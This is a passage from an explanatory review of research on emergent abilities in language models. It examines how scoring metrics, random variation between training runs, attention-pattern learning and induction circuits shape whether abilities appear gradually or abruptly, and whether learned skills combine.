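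Scores on individual questions can't show whether progress is gradual if the measure ignores the shape of the curve. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used correlations, including a rank correlation, which measures only whether larger models score higher. If eight models are ordered by compute, and their log-likelihoods rise slightly with each model from −9.0 to −8.4 over the first seven, then jump to −0.5 for the eighth, the rank correlation with compute is 1. Their finding that about 90% of questions on ARC Challenge have a correlation above 0.75 is good evidence that scores on most questions generally rise with compute, but it doesn't show that they rise gradually.

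Log-likelihood also gives great weight to changes in tiny probabilities. It rises by 4.6 when the probability of the correct answer goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but by only 2.3 when it goes from 10% to 99%, even though the second change makes an unreliable model dependable. Most of a smooth improvement may therefore happen while the model still almost always fails the task, and it may reflect general learning about what kind of word comes next.

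The same property can give the less accurate of two models the lower loss. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions and one in a billion on the tenth. It would answer about eight questions correctly, and its average loss is 2.17. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 20% on all ten questions. It would answer only about two correctly, yet its average loss is 1.61.

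A smooth curve may also be unpredictable, as in the example with two circuits. A jump could therefore disappear under a continuous score even if researchers could not have predicted the ability. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that jumps disappear under a continuous score on several tasks, but that researchers could have predicted the ability on fewer.

A continuous score can bend even when there is no threshold. The probability of the correct option can't show much progress while a model is barely better than guessing, and performance on a task that needs several skills will rise slowly at first even if each skill improves steadily. The bend on MMLU is evidence against the claim that a continuous score always removes emergence, but it doesn't show that a network of skills has reached a critical density.

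The most informative measure for a multiple-choice task is probably the gap between the log-likelihoods of the right answer and the strongest wrong one, tracked separately for each question. This gap doesn't grow just because every option becomes more likely, and it can change even while accuracy is stuck at the level of guessing. Steady widening on most questions from the smallest models onwards would strongly support the metric account, while a gap that stayed flat and then opened on many questions at the same size would point to a real change in the model. The evidence from LaMDA, where right and wrong answers separated late, leans towards a real change, but it consists of averages over three tasks. Researchers would also need models at closely spaced sizes, and several training runs at each size to distinguish a trend from random variation between runs.

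## What repeated training runs and network internals show

A scaling curve with one training run per model size can't show whether every large model gains an ability or only some runs gain it by luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of small networks to find out how much luck matters. Other researchers have looked inside networks at the point where an ability appears.

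### Addition networks that succeed or fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers starting with the last digit and used markers that showed which digits belonged together. Earlier work had found that these aids help transformers add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any they trained on.

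The researchers varied the size of the networks either by keeping six layers and using from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, or by keeping eight heads per layer and using from 1 to 12 layers. An attention head is a part of the network that selects earlier tokens and reads information from them. At each size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seed.

None of the smallest networks could add 40-digit numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high exact-match scores and one with low. Exact match on such a long answer could exaggerate small differences between runs, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues also used a continuous score. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged over all the sums. Averaging the loss within each answer instead would hide most failures. If 39 digits have a loss of 0.001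 and one has a loss of 5, the average is only 0.13, although the answer is almost certainly wrong.

The runs still formed two clusters under the worst-token loss. This score is continuous, but its logarithm could still create an artifact by stretching part of the scale and splitting one cluster into two. That explanation is unlikely, because the clusters remained when the researchers used the lowest token probability without the logarithm.

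Successful runs first appeared in networks with two heads per layer or, in the other series, with three layers. The researchers call this the minimum capacity for the task. It lies below the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher who trained only one network per size would probably overestimate how large a network has to be. (An appendix lists two-layer networks among the most clearly clustered, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three.)

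### How gradual odds can look like a jump

Apart from the step from two to three layers, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, and so did their average accuracy. But the most common score jumped. The made-up example below shows how this can happen when failed runs score 2%, successful runs score 90%, and only the chance of success changes with size.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Most common score |
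|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size has a 55% chance of getting a curve with a single jump from 2% to 90%. In just over a third of these single-jump curves, the jump falls between sizes 3 and 4. In nearly all of the other 45% of curves, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

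Zhao, Qin and colleagues show a real case from a second task, in which networks trained to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60. Among 250 seeds, the curves across network sizes ranged from one with a sharp jump to an almost straight line. Sharing a seed number doesn't meaningfully connect networks of different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

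This is a problem for the metric account, which implies that runs should form one cluster under a continuous score and improve predictably from one model size to the next. It is also a problem for the threshold skill-graph models, in which the training texts and the model's size determine whether a giant component exists. If they were right, runs of the same size on the same kind of data would nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, except close to the threshold. But in the addition experiment, some runs still failed at the largest sizes, far above the minimum capacity.

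These results still show a real threshold, because successful runs appear abruptly at the minimum capacity. In the counting task, single-layer networks failed on long sequences however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a task with several sequential steps needs a certain number of layers. But a forecaster can use the threshold only to predict when success becomes possible, which may be well before it becomes likely.

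Changes in the odds that a training run succeeds can also make larger models look worse. As the four-layer counting networks got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose again, while the average among successful runs kept improving. Wei had argued that exact-match scoring can't turn steady improvement into a dip like this. Here the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded, but the researchers don't explain why wider networks should fail more often.

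### What separates the clusters

A failed run hasn't necessarily learned less than a successful one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and one that moves the main auxiliary, as English requires. The test uses sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-auxiliary rule gives a grammatical question.

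Most of the three-layer networks scored around 70% on this test and formed a single cluster. Among the six-layer networks, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. A score of 0% means the network consistently applied the wrong rule, so larger size made the networks more systematic but didn't determine which rule they learned. The addition results may have a similar explanation, because sums of up to 35 digits don't determine what a network should do with 40-digit sums.

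Training large language models from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so the researchers simulated repeated runs. They started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training all of the model's parameters on different mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

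When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% on the MMLU test. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every model scored around 25% or higher. The model with 1.5 billion parameters formed a single cluster at or above the guessing level with 10% MMLU data, so a larger model needed less practice. (The main text reports 80 runs per mixture for this model, but an appendix gives 20.)

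The split remained when the researchers used log-likelihood. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU data, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. If there were only one peak, a split this clear would occur less than once in a thousand times. Among the models trained on 5% MMLU data, log-likelihood showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect under the metric account. The loss on the models' training text formed a single smooth cluster.

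However, the clusters mostly reflect the answer format. Random guessing scores 25%, so a model near 0% isn't producing valid option letters. Scoring by log-likelihood doesn't remove this problem. A model that has learned the format but can't answer the questions can give the correct letter a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39, while one that hasn't learned the format might give it 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9. The turning point Du and colleagues found on MMLU starts from 25%, so it is a different transition. The Qwen results don't show whether knowledge or reasoning also emerges in some runs and not in others.

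The simulation also differs from real repeated training because all 80 copies started with the same weights in most of the network, and the original model had already learned to do MMLU. The experiment therefore measures how often a damaged model recovers an ability, which may differ from how often a new model acquires it.

Other abilities vary much less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports grammar tests on language models trained with three seeds in each of 96 configurations. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.02, and 90% of gaps were at most 0.16. Three seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures, since if one run in ten failed, all three seeds would still succeed 73% of the time. But if grammar runs often split into clusters as evenly as the addition runs did, this comparison would have shown many such splits.

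### An ability that appears between two checkpoints

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete training runs of ordinary language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. After the first few hundred steps, each run has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

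The main test is a single prompt in which a string appears twice, with its last token missing the second time. A model passes if it gives the missing token the highest probability. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs passed by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models passed earlier on average, although the timing varied widely between seeds at the same model size.

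Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. This score is continuous and covers a single token, so neither answer length nor a pass mark can explain the jump. But 1,000 steps of Pythia training cover about 2 billion tokens, so the probability could have climbed gradually between checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues also plot the probability rather than its logarithm. A probability that started at one in a million and rose tenfold at every checkpoint would look flat on such a plot until the last two or three checkpoints.

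The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the network. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens read so far, and these weights form its attention pattern. The researchers inserted the patterns from the first checkpoint that passed the test into the checkpoint before it, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance.

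The earlier model kept all its other parameters, including those that determine what information a head passes on, so it could apparently already use the relevant information but not find it. Baherwani and colleagues report similar results for completing numbered lists, repeating part of a word, and working out which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. In the recipient task, a head that had split its attention between John and Mary moved most of it to Mary, the right answer.

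A jump on a single prompt doesn't imply a jump on a benchmark. Different strings became repeatable at different times within the same run, so an average over many strings would rise more gradually. All ten of the largest models passed the main test, but only seven could repeat every string in a larger set. In those seven, the 16 most important heads for one string overlapped with those for another about five times as much as expected by chance, but the overlap covered less than a quarter of the heads involved. The researchers suspect that the models acquire the ability to copy all at once, but learn separately for different strings when to use it.

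Some sudden changes do affect whole groups of examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes such changes in both arithmetic and English, where they are hidden in the average loss.

These changes all happen during training. If all seeds of a given size learned at the same step, the changes would also produce a jump across model sizes. But the timing varies between seeds, so the share of successful models rises more gradually with size. Baherwani and colleagues' results therefore show abrupt learning in individual runs, but not a critical model size.

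### Why repetition needs two heads

Suppose the prompt is "red cup lamp red cup" and the model has to predict "lamp". A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, so "lamp" is marked as following "cup". At the final "cup", a copying head attends to the token marked as following "cup", which is "lamp", and copies it into the prediction. Researchers call this pair an induction circuit and the copying head an induction head.

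Neither head can do the task alone, because the copying head has nothing to match without the previous-token head, and the information about previous tokens reaches the prediction only through the copying head. Baherwani and colleagues found that both kinds of head were among the most important for repetition. This is a small example of two parts combining, and the success rate behaves like the product in the skill-combination account.

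However, the transplants don't prove that one head depends on the other. In the later checkpoint, the copying head's pattern already points to "lamp", so inserting that pattern into the earlier model gives it the result of the search.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence by intervening throughout training. They trained a two-layer transformer on prompts that showed two handwritten characters with labels, followed by another character to label. The labels changed at random between prompts, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing between the two labels in the prompt, and then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

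The researchers repeated the training but supplied parts of the circuit in perfect form from the start. The table shows how the network learned the rest.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a sudden drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | About the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Sudden drop over about 75,000 iterations |
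| Everything except copying the label | Smooth from the beginning |
| Everything except matching the characters | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden change may occur because the network has to learn three parts together, each of which it can learn gradually on its own. They illustrate this with a model whose output is the product of three adjustable quantities, a · b · c. Training changes each quantity at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, so a changes about a hundred times more slowly than if both were 1. All three therefore stay small for a long time and then rise together.

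Here the multiplication happens inside the network, and the jump appears in the training loss itself. The jump doesn't require an all-or-nothing score, an indivisible skill like those the quantization model assumes, or a giant component. The experiment therefore supports a version of the skill-combination account in which the parts improve smoothly when learned separately, but the combined ability appears abruptly.

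The parts also responded separately to changes in the data. When Singh and colleagues added character classes, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. Adding labels slowed copying instead. Either change delayed the sudden drop in loss. This is good evidence that the parts are distinct, although the network was tiny and the data were artificial.

The same study shows why disabling part of a trained network can give misleading results. The strongest of the second layer's eight heads reached 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the other heads could perform the same function. The skill-combination account predicts that disabling a skill will harm every task that needs it, but a test can miss this effect if the network has spare copies of that skill.

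The timing of induction heads can also be surprisingly regular. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of training updates before they form follows a power law:

updates ∝ (batch size)^−0.47 · (context length)^−0.59

Batch size is the number of text sequences per update, and context length is the number of tokens in each sequence. In six configurations repeated with three seeds, the typical variation between seeds was about 2% to 16%. Repeating a particular string was less predictable in the Pythia models, perhaps because a model also has to learn when to use its induction heads.

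### The search for the right pattern

Nobody can specify the correct attention pattern for text in advance, so Baherwani and colleagues also used an artificial task called a linear map. The network receives 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more. Each new bit indicates whether three particular earlier bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, and the network has to learn which three.

The overall loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly. Each drop came when the network learned the correct positions for one output bit. When the researchers directed the attention heads towards the right positions from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant positions instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but a network with directed attention finished in fewer than 1,000.

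The task was hardest when the answer depended on about half of the bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million ways to choose half. Networks given 32 bits learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless the answer depended on a single bit or on all 32.

Networks with more attention heads did better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so having more heads raises the chance that one finds it. If each of H heads has a small chance r of finding the pattern at every step, the chance of success after T steps is

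1 − exp(−H · r · T)

With a made-up r of 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 training steps, this gives a success rate of 18% for two heads, 55% for eight and 96% for 32. Individual runs would learn abruptly at random times, larger networks would learn earlier on average, and the share of successful runs would rise gradually with size. This matches the main findings from Pythia, even though the model has only one obstacle and doesn't combine skills. It doesn't explain the minimum capacity in the addition experiment, where more training might not have helped because the networks had already converged on their training data.

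An abrupt change can also happen without a sudden change in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads still developed when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the period when the heads normally form. The researchers conclude that training contributes steadily until a critical amount has accumulated. That would fit Lubana and colleagues' percolation theory, but Singh and colleagues' product of three parts could behave the same way.

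### Reusable skills or a single bottleneck

Baherwani and colleagues describe learning attention patterns as the bottleneck for the abilities they tested. To show that reusable skills combine, researchers would also have to find that a model uses the same part of its network for several tasks, and that it learns this part before the tasks that need it.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests the order in which open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and a composite task combines the two to turn "run" into "RUNNING". A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's exact-match accuracy passes a fixed level, such as 80%.

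In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three they learned it before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, the composite would come last in about 25 cases. The order in which models learned the tasks was similar across model families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

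The result is weaker evidence for skill combination than it looks. If a composite task requires two operations and its accuracy is the product of theirs, it can't reach 80% until both operations are at least 80% reliable. The composite would therefore come last even if the model had no separate, reusable skills. The 22 exceptions are harder to explain, though some may have occurred only because the test of a component was unusually difficult. All three cases where the composite came before both components involved finding a word's first letter.

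The study also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change over training, using how similar the model's internal activity on that task was to its activity on other tasks. When the comparison included other composite tasks, predicted accuracy was off by about 11 percentage points on average. With only simple tasks, the error rose to 24 points, although the predictions followed the ups and downs of the real curves almost as well (an average r² of 0.69 instead of 0.75). Simple tasks therefore predicted the shape of the improvement better than its level, which would make sense if combining skills adds a difficulty of its own, like the factor c in the two-hop formula.

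Models don't always learn the parts of a task in the order a person would. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learning arithmetic often acquire subskills in reverse or in parallel. For example, they may learn the higher digits of an answer before the lower ones, which is the reverse of what the skill-combination account predicts. The study suggests that models learn from whatever correlations the training data offer. In a sum such as 556 + 497, the leading digits alone show that the answer is roughly 900 to 1,100, but one of the two final digits alone gives no information about the answer's last digit. The order of learning is evidence against the obvious list of skills for addition, but models may still combine other skills.

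The parts of an internal mechanism can appear in a more orderly sequence. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on prompts that asked them to label items from examples. Both could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. The smaller model learned to withhold a label when none was repeated only after several hundred billion tokens of training, while the larger one already did so on most prompts at its first checkpoint. Retrieving the label for an item's class came last. According to the study, the parts also depend on one another in the order of copying, withholding, and retrieval. The larger model's checkpoints start too late to show which of the first two it learned first. The smaller model never learned the full task, so having the earlier parts wasn't enough.

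Whether a network seems to reuse parts depends on which parts researchers examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for the components that mattered most on different examples of the same task. For large components, such as attention heads, the median reuse was 78% to 89%, depending on the method. For individual neurons it was about 4%. High reuse didn't guarantee importance, since disabling the components that models reused for Boolean logic had little effect. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) adds that different models can rely on different types of attention pattern to identify the recipient in a sentence. An interpretable pattern in one model may therefore not be a general skill that all models acquire.

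Even much larger models than those Baherwani and colleagues tested can fail to combine two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, named someone in that group who was born in the same year as each of three other people, and asked when one of the second group was born. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The prompt contained all the facts, so a failure to memorise them can't explain the result.

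*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that skills can also interfere with each other. The study taught models separate skills through soft prompts, which are inputs that researchers train while leaving the model unchanged. Some skills worked well alone but failed in combination. In a test with two number bases, a working combination could fail when the researchers replaced one version of a skill with another that worked equally well alone. Extra training on combinations could repair some failures, but it sometimes damaged the original skill. The researchers intervened on the models' internals but could not identify the mechanism behind the failures.
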